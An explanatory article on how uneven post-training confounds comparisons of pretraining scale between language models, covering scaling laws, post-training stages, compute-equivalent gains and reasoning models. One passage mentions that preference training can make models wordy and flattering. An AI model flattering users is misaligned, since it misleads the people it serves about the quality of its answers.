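# Post-training quality as a confound when comparing pretraining scale across AI models

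## Pretraining, post-training and what a test score combines

A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two main phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. During post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Researchers measure pretraining scale, the amount of computation used in pretraining, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

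Developers have raised pretraining scale steeply since 2020, and people disagree about whether raising it further still makes models much more capable. Much of that argument rests on comparisons between finished models, which also differ in their post-training. This difference is a confound because weaker post-training can hide what a larger model gained from extra pretraining. If a larger model scores no better on some test than a smaller one, commentators who conclude that the extra pretraining didn't help may therefore be wrong.

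### Predicting the next token

Software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more.

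A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. It continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert shows the difference with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model already contained the fact, and post-training changed how the model used it in a response.

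Researchers grade a base model by its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or simply loss: the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts each token of a text, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5 after "I", then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and their average, 1.46, is the log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 4.3, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3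 equally likely tokens. The model must not have trained on the test text. Since different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, researchers who compare models from different developers often divide the sum of the negative logarithms, converted to bits, by the text's length in bytes instead (bits per byte).

### What a scaling law covers

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the run. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) varied the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the amount of data and the compute. They estimated compute at roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. When compute was divided well between model size and data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, a trend they report across eight orders of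 magnitude.

With an exponent that small, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.67 after one tenfold increase, 2.38 after a second and 2.12 after a third, with drops of 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26. Each tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before it and reduces the loss by a smaller absolute amount, so a curve of loss against compute looks as if it is levelling off even when the law holds exactly.

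Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the top of their range, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later versions of the law therefore add a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is compute, *A* and α are fitted constants, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, has separate terms for model size and data above such a floor, and equates the floor with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. Curves with a floor can forecast loss well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one fitted to much smaller runs, with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code with high accuracy.

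Nobody knows where the loss floor is. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it from a curve fit at 0.317 nats per byte for a collection of recent text (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best base model measured there, reaches 0.334, about 5 percent above the floor, so little room may be left if that estimate is right. The paper also reports that some of its other results change with the floor one assumes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post giving the losses of its own base models, OpenAI says that it does not know the entropy of its test data either. It expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as the floor comes near. If so, a flattening loss curve would be a poor guide to how much models are improving, but OpenAI offers no measurements to support this forecast.

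The law also describes loss, but most people care about test scores, and the relationship between the two is much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes smooth curves for averages over many tasks, while individual tasks may improve, stall or get worse as models grow.

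*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that pretraining loss does correspond to capability, even across changes of architecture and tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Comparisons between two companies' models almost never meet that condition, because the companies train on different data.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss covers only the tokens of the answer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, uses this loss in its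 runs on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

Preference training comes next. Its raw material is a set of prompts with two answers each and a judgement, from a person or an AI system, of which answer is better. In the original method, developers first train a separate reward model *r* to score answers, so that the probability of answer *w* beating answer *l* on prompt *x* is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

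where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and Lambert reckons that it reaches about 80 percent or more of the final performance. Preference training yields answers that people like better as a whole. They are not always more accurate, and Lambert lists wordiness and flattery among the side effects.

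The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests. The program rewards correct attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely, so the model gets better at checkable tasks. At a large enough scale, this training also produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

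A recipe is one fixed combination of post-training data, methods, settings and compute. Recipes have changed quickly, as the data sizes in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show:

| Recipe | Supervised examples | Preference data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 10,000 | 33,000 prompts | 31,000 prompts, scored by a reward model |
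| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | about 1 million | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | over 100,000 at the start, about 800,000 later | reward models, in the last stage | checkable problems, repeated "until convergence" |

In 2026 several developers moved to training specialist models and then distilling them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Lambert observes that post-training recipes now vary more between developers than they used to, so two models released in the same month may have been trained very differently after pretraining.

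Spending on post-training has also grown. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67 to 7 percent of the total, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5 to 55 percent, though the figures for the later quarters are projections. Pretraining could still be growing in absolute terms, because total compute is growing fast. If the estimate is roughly right, post-training is no longer a cheap final step at these two companies.

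*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the clearest public account of how developers adapt a post-training recipe to a base model. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training. The team spent part of those 9 days trying out settings, including four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, because theory does not yet predict which settings suit a given base model. They had developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter one. After the release, they continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, and the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, performed better even though its base model was the same.

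### Mid-training and inference-time compute

Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on selected data, often including instructions and worked solutions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents among its targets. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of mid-training after about 5.5 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, and the team included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training.

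A "base model" may therefore already have had much training that resembles post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) uses a test built from how-to procedures to score OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same institute, at successive stages of training. The model scored 10.43 after ordinary pretraining, 22.29 after mid-training and 27.36 after post-training. Mid-training added more than twice as many points as post-training, while the last fifth of ordinary pretraining had added only 1.6. The 1-billion-parameter version rose from 1.59 to 6.39 with mid-training, then slipped to 5.96 after post-training. This is a single test, and it may exaggerate the effect if it rewards the format of the mid-training data. Still, the institute releases the mid-trained checkpoint as the base model, so comparing released base models does not isolate pretraining scale either.

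Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for example on a long chain of reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with both training compute and compute per answer. Users can now often choose how much compute a model uses to answer. *OpenAI:モデルの知能、性能、料金*, a Japanese-language ranking of OpenAI models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points at its "max" setting, 58 at "xhigh" and 56 at "high". The older GPT-5.5 scores 55 at "xhigh", so Sol leads by three points when both models use that setting, but by only one when Sol is set to "high". Log-perplexity does not reflect these differences because, as OpenAI points out, chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without changing its perplexity.

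### One number from several causes

The score of a released model thus reflects its base model, its post-training recipe, its inference-time compute and the test set-up. The set-up includes the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts allowed and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and passes its output along. Together, these factors can change a score greatly. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 43.8 and Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2. We cannot credit all 52 points to post-training, because the two scores come from different test suites and the Think model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

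The previous generation's base model of the same size, OLMo 2, scores 31.0 on MATH in the same suite as the Olmo 3 base, so the two bases are about 13 points apart. The released models, OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, score 49.2 and 96.2 in a shared suite, a gap of 47 points. Someone who saw only the released models' scores could easily attribute the whole gap to differences between the bases.

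Anyone can look up the intermediate figures for Olmo, but for most leading models outsiders have only the combined result. Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen 3 32B, the open model that Ettinger and colleagues treat as a main rival to theirs. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training. Companies also tend to treat pretraining measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. When OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures in November 2026, the newspaper found none available from other laboratories.

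## How uneven post-training can reverse a comparison of scale

A confound is something that varies with the factor under study and also affects the result. If a hospital gives its best surgeon the sickest patients, her patients may survive at a lower rate than her colleagues' patients. Similarly, if a larger model gets weaker post-training, it may perform worse than a smaller one despite the advantage of its pretraining scale.

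Suppose a developer pretrains a small base model and a large one with ten times the compute. The developer also has two post-training recipes, an old one and a better new one. These are the test scores, all invented:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Small base | 54 | 65 |
| Large base (ten times the compute) | 62 | unknown: nobody trained it |

The developer releases the large base with the old recipe and the small base with the new one. The public sees that the large model scores 62 and the small one 65, and concludes that ten times the compute lowered the score by three points. Matched post-training means giving every base model the same recipe. When both bases receive the old recipe, the small one scores 54 and the large one 62, so the extra compute raised the score by eight points.

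### The general form

The observed difference between two released models is the effect of scale plus the effect of the difference in recipe. If *S* is the score for a given base and recipe, then in the example

$$\underbrace{S(\text{large, old}) - S(\text{small, new})}_{\text{observed: } -3} = \underbrace{S(\text{large, old}) - S(\text{small, old})}_{\text{scale: } +8} + \underbrace{S(\text{small, old}) - S(\text{small, new})}_{\text{recipe: } -11}$$

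The larger model scores lower whenever the smaller one's advantage from post-training exceeds the gain from scale. An outsider usually knows only the difference in scores, not how much each factor contributed. If the larger model scores three points lower, scale might have added eight points while its post-training recipe took away eleven, or scale might have added nothing while the recipe took away three. Different recipes alone therefore don't prove that scale helped. In this example, one would also have to show that the smaller model's newer recipe was worth more than three points.

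The size of the recipe effect also depends on the test. A recipe full of mathematics problems will distort a comparison on a mathematics test more than a comparison on a general knowledge test. A reader commenting on *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a 2025 blog post on GPT-4.5, wrote that OpenAI's post-training became more effective over successive generations of models, and perhaps also more focused on the tests people cite.

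The empty cell matters too, because the effect of scale can depend on the recipe. If the new recipe added eleven points to the large base, as it did to the small one, the large model would score 73. But what a recipe adds can depend on the base. If the large model reached only 66, scale would be worth eight points under the old recipe and one point under the new.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on a family of open models, gives the scores of a smaller model, Flash, and a larger one, Pro, on the coding benchmark DeepSWE at the start and end of reinforcement learning. Active parameters are those a model uses for a single token.

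| | Start of reinforcement learning | End of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Flash (15 billion active parameters) | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| Pro (42 billion active parameters) | 58.4 | 72.6 |

Pro leads Flash by 9.7 points before reinforcement learning and by 6.9 after it. If Xiaomi had released Pro without reinforcement learning next to the finished Flash, Pro would have trailed by 7.3. The two bases did not gain equally, as one might assume they would. Flash gained 17 points, and the same gain would have taken Pro to 75.4, which is 2.8 points above its actual score.

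These two models differ more in size than in pretraining compute, because Flash trained on 48 trillion tokens and Pro on 30 trillion. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, Pro's pretraining took only about 1.75 times as much compute as Flash's. The reversal is real, but it doesn't show the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

When researchers compare post-training methods, the base model is the confound. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) points out that each paper on a new method reports results on different base models, data and tests. It compares eight methods on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained both with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Together with the 7-billion-parameter model, this gave a two-by-two design for separating the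 effect of size from the effect of LoRA.

Nobody can run such an experiment on models that companies have already released. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that scaling laws describe training under controlled recipes, while the scores of released models reflect very different ones. It therefore estimates, for each level of pretraining compute, a score near the top of what post-trained models achieve. These near-top scores rise with compute much more consistently than the scores of base models do. Comparing models by these scores removes part of the confound because it leaves out poorly post-trained models. The comparison would still understate the value of scale if nobody had yet post-trained the largest base models well.

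### When the larger model has the newer recipe

The error can also exaggerate the benefit of scale. Suppose the developer in the invented example trains the large base with the new recipe and compares its score of 73 with the small base's score of 54 under the old recipe. The gap is 19 points, but only eight of them come from scale.

People have disagreed in this way about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. It was far better at cyberattacks than earlier models. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author has no inside information and calls it highly speculative, guesses that Mythos has 10 to 20 trillion parameters and is the next step in pretraining scale. But the author credits most of the jump in cyberattack ability to reinforcement learning on cyberattack tasks. The gains were huge in cyberattacks, substantial in software engineering and smaller in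 most other fields, whereas the author thinks pretraining brings "broad but modest" improvements.

By contrast, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same release, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected that larger or better pretraining substantially drove the new generation of models. The analysis also estimates a jump of about eight points from Anthropic's graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, but Mythos came two months after the model before it. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research but keeps the details secret.

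Both explanations may be partly right, since Greenblatt was talking about general capability and the blog post mainly about one skill. A spike in a single field suggests targeted training. A broad rise is weaker evidence for pretraining, because a developer can post-train on many fields at once. The blog post predicts that existing open base models, given similar reinforcement learning, will reach similar cyberattack ability within about a year. Testing such a model would help by showing how a smaller base performs with the newer recipe.

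An investor's blog post, *Gemini 3 Proves Pretraining Scaling Laws Intact*, makes a simpler version of the mistake. It treats the model's large gains over Gemini 2.5 as a success for pretraining, but it relies on a statement by Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, who credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. His statement supports the view that pretraining still helped but does not show by how much.

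### Why large bases often get weaker post-training

There are practical reasons to expect uneven post-training to put the largest base models at a disadvantage, whereas if recipes differed at random, the errors would tend to cancel over many comparisons. The research organization Epoch AI gave several of these reasons in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on what OpenAI had probably done and why. Epoch AI was reasoning from outside the company, but most of its reasons would apply to any developer.

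Reinforcement learning costs more per attempt on a larger model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives rough formulas for the cost. For GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, the cost of a batch is approximately

$$K B\, C_{\text{fwd}}(N, L_r) + 6NBKL$$

Here *B* is the number of prompts, *K* the number of answers to each, *N* the number of parameters, *L*ᵣ the length of an answer and *L* the length of prompt and answer together. *C*fwd is the compute the model uses to produce an answer. The left-hand term is the compute for writing the answers, the right-hand term is the compute for updating the model, and both grow with *N*.

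Writing the answers can take most of the time, because a model produces one token after another and the chips must keep reading its weights from memory. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that this phase took 84 to 91 percent of the time when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95 percent at 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70 percent of computing resources for 16,000-token answers. As *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the slowest answers in a batch can hold up everything else. Xiaomi designed around this delay by interrupting unfinished answers and resuming them in the next round. For Pro, writing answers accounted for 43.8 percent of the cost, updating the model for 43.5 percent, and grading for the rest.

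Xiaomi spent a total of $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Pro cost about 2.9 times as much and has 2.8 times as many active parameters. The close match may be partly luck, since the cost also depends on the number of training steps and the length of the answers.

Larger models may need fewer attempts, which would offset some of the extra compute each attempt takes. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the larger ones consistently learned more efficiently. A model that uses ten times as much compute per attempt may therefore need less than ten times as much to achieve the same improvement.

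A fixed release date also limits post-training. A large pretraining run can last many months, and developers can't do the final post-training until the base model is ready, so every extra month of pretraining leaves one less for post-training. Epoch AI argues that competition put OpenAI under this kind of time pressure, and that a new, larger pretraining run followed by post-training would have taken too long. Olmo 3 improved with 21 more days of reinforcement learning after its release, which shows that a deadline can end post-training while a model is still improving, even at 32 billion parameters.

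Developers can also run fewer experiments on a large base, because each test of data, learning rates or reward schemes takes more compute and usually more time. *SortedRL* cites 15 to 20 minutes for one round of writing answers with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, writing answers alone would take 10 to 14 days in a trial of 1,000 rounds. Epoch AI notes that new reasoning techniques are easier to scale up on smaller models, and that this led companies to focus for a time on releasing relatively small ones. Developers may therefore train a large base with a recipe they tuned on another model, or with one that predates the newest techniques.

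The cost of serving users may also lead a developer not to train a large model for long reasoning at all. The computation for an answer is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, so a model with five times the parameters costs about five times as much to run for a chain of reasoning of the same length, and is likely to be slower. Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs mattered for GPT-5, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller, cheaper one. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* adds that a model with five times the parameters is cheaper to serve if it needs less than a fifth of the tokens to reach the same answer.

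None of these obstacles is permanent. Xiaomi put its larger model through the same kind of reinforcement learning as its smaller one, though it paid nearly three times as much. The bias against large base models should be strongest when post-training techniques are new and changing fast, because that is when the gap between old and new recipes is widest.

### Three meanings of a plateau

A plateau claim is a claim that further pretraining scale no longer brings worthwhile gains in capability. "Plateau" can mean that returns per unit of compute have fallen, that developers have stopped increasing compute, or that the gain is no longer worth its price. Uneven post-training confounds each of these claims differently.

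The claim that returns have fallen is about the effect of scale itself, so uneven post-training can directly undermine it. Scaling laws already predict diminishing returns, so a real fall would mean gains smaller than the established trend predicts, with post-training held equal. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tries to isolate pretraining by using eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. It fits a trend of benchmark scores against pretraining compute and finds GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. This evidence is suggestive, because the analysis assumes that training efficiency changed little within the Llama family and still compares one company's training recipe with another's. Uneven post-training can also hide a real fall in returns if newer and larger models have better recipes.

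The claim that developers have stopped increasing compute is about how much compute they used, so test scores can't settle it and differences in post-training don't confound it. For some time it was largely true of the best models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the preceding two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

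OpenAI's own loss figures fit that account. The commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* interprets them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. It also reports researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. This suggests a return to very large runs, though the total compute can't be calculated without the run's duration.

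A pause in pretraining spending is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working, because developers had other reasons to pause. SemiAnalysis mentions pretraining problems at OpenAI that the company later fixed. Post-training was also much cheaper. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training adds $4 million, while tripling the pretraining adds $400 million, and Epoch AI judged that new reasoning techniques made tripling the post-training at least as useful. A developer could have expected the usual gains from more pretraining and still have put additional money into post-training.

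The claim that the gain isn't worth its price combines a measurement with a judgement about value. The confound can distort the measurement, making an eight-point gain look like a three-point loss, but it doesn't change the price. Suppose that in the invented example the extra pretraining cost $90 million and the new recipe $2 million. Someone who knew all three scores in the table would still buy the recipe first, since it adds eleven points for far less money. The developer would then need the missing score, for the large base with the new recipe, to judge whether it beats 65 by enough to justify $90 million.

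The cost of post-training relative to pretraining also changes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and expected that tripling it would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that reinforcement learning for every field customers care about is expensive and that training in one field can damage abilities in another, while pretraining improves many at once. So even if more pretraining was a poor investment in early 2025, that may no longer have been true a year later.

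## How much post-training adds, measured in pretraining compute

In the invented example, the new recipe added 11 points to the small base, while ten times the pretraining compute added eight. Points are hard to compare across tests, because 11 points on an easy test may mean less than three on a hard one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) instead expresses improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow, under the old recipe, to raise the score as much as the new recipe does.

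To calculate it, researchers score a model with pretraining compute *C* under the old recipe and again under the new one. They then estimate *C′*, the compute that a model with the old recipe would need to reach the second score. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points and the recipe adds Δ points, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/b}$$

In the example, Δ is 11 and *b* is 8, so the gain is 10 to the power 11/8, or about 24. If ten times the compute costs $90 million more, the small base would have cost $10 million to pretrain. Using 24 times the pretraining compute would cost roughly another $230 million, while the recipe that achieves the same score costs $2 million.

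A smaller model with a better post-training recipe outperforms a larger one if the recipe's compute-equivalent gain exceeds the ratio of their pretraining compute. Here the gain was 24 and the ratio was ten, so the smaller model outperformed the larger one. It would have lost narrowly if the larger model had used 30 times its pretraining compute.

### Where the conversion breaks down

The result is very sensitive to *b*. If ten times the compute were worth seven points instead of eight, the gain would be 37, and at four points it would be 562. On a saturated test, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum, more compute barely raises the score, so the calculated gain can become enormous. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high figure may reflect how little scale helps on that test rather than how much the recipe helps.

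Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which implies that the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of at least 67. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to score against the logarithm of compute, which gave a factor of 1,700. When Minerva also wrote many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the fit gave 1.2 million. They considered some of these fitted values implausibly high, and most of their estimates are lower bounds from direct comparisons like the first one.

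Scaling up pretraining alone can't produce some skills at any affordable scale. A language model without tools can't browse the web or run code, however long it is pretrained, so there is no meaningful figure for the pretraining compute it would need to match a model with those tools. A very large gain may also correspond to a pretraining run that would need more text than is available.

A gain measured on one base model may not hold for another. In the less favorable version of the example, the new recipe raised the large base's score only from 62 to 66. Those four points equal a factor of 3.2 in pretraining compute, while the same recipe was worth a factor of 24 on the small base. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an efficiency gain as a leftward shift of the curve of capability against compute. However, the size of the shift can vary along the curve. *Linkpost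 on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and zero against another.

### Before and after on the same base

The most direct evidence comes from scoring one base model before and after post-training. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions. Human labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model used about 130 times as much pretraining compute.

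Davidson and colleagues estimate that, judged by labellers' preferences, post-training was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute more than 3,900-fold, while using about 0.3 percent as much compute as pretraining. They multiplied a gain of more than 30-fold from supervised fine-tuning by one of more than 130-fold from reinforcement learning. They call this metric overly optimistic because the training optimized for exactly what the labellers were judging. They also suspect that gains from several techniques usually combine to less than their product. The gain was above 130-fold on three ordinary benchmarks, one for truthfulness and two for summarizing, but there was little or no gain on many others.

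OpenAI similarly found in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that post-training barely changed the model's exam scores. One likely reason is that multiple-choice exams mainly test knowledge from pretraining, in a format that a base model can complete. The comparison also predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how much newer post-training methods can add.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds the same pattern across thousands of open models. Base models score close to the best post-trained models with the same pretraining compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

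The same work checks whether those near-top scores change over time by fitting a curve to one period's models and comparing it with the next period's. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, the earlier curve still fitted well, with a coverage error of at most two percentage points. In mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. So a large model with year-old post-training would probably lose little on MMLU-Pro but much more in competition mathematics.

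Davidson and colleagues surveyed a wider range of improvements. They count any technique applied after the initial training, including better prompts and programs that let a model act as an agent. The examples below all involve further training:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | above 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
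| Verification: a trained checker picks the best of 100 solutions | above 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science and engineering tests, above 67 on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Orca: fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they point out that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their methods look good. Some of the larger models in those comparisons, including PaLM 540B, were also trained on too little data for their size, which makes the techniques that beat them look stronger than they were. The gain from asking a model to reason step by step was smaller when the team recalculated it using more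 recent models.

### Reasoning training and longer answers

Reasoning models brought a larger and more general change to the training recipe. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across three science and mathematics tests, and for a similar pair of Claude models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than their counterparts.

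If that central value is right, a reasoning model should roughly match a model with ten times its pretraining compute and no reasoning training, at least on such tests. The uncertainty is large. OpenAI has not confirmed which base each reasoning model came from, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The fitted curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods. Newer models on the curve were trained with better methods as well as more compute, so it may overstate the effect of compute alone and therefore understate the gain from reasoning training.

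The benefit also differs by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were only slightly better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. This training works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks tend to use such tasks, so the average probably overstates the benefit for everyday work.

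Part of the gain comes from the model writing more before it answers. Epoch AI tried to separate this effect from that of training by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training may also come from longer answers.

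Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) attributes a much larger share of the improvement to longer answers. Ord draws a trend line through a reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. He credits reinforcement learning with the gap between that line and the base model's score, measured at the base model's own answer length, and attributes the rest to longer answers. On the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning added 6 points and reasoning for up to 30 times as long added 28. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for 82 percent of the improvement there, and for 63 and 92 percent on two other benchmarks.

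Ord extended the argument that month in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concluding that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly. His evidence is mostly OpenAI's own charts for o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute. Ord combines this with earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference-time compute is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Together, these figures imply that reinforcement learning would need a million times as much compute to match that 100-fold increase in pretraining.

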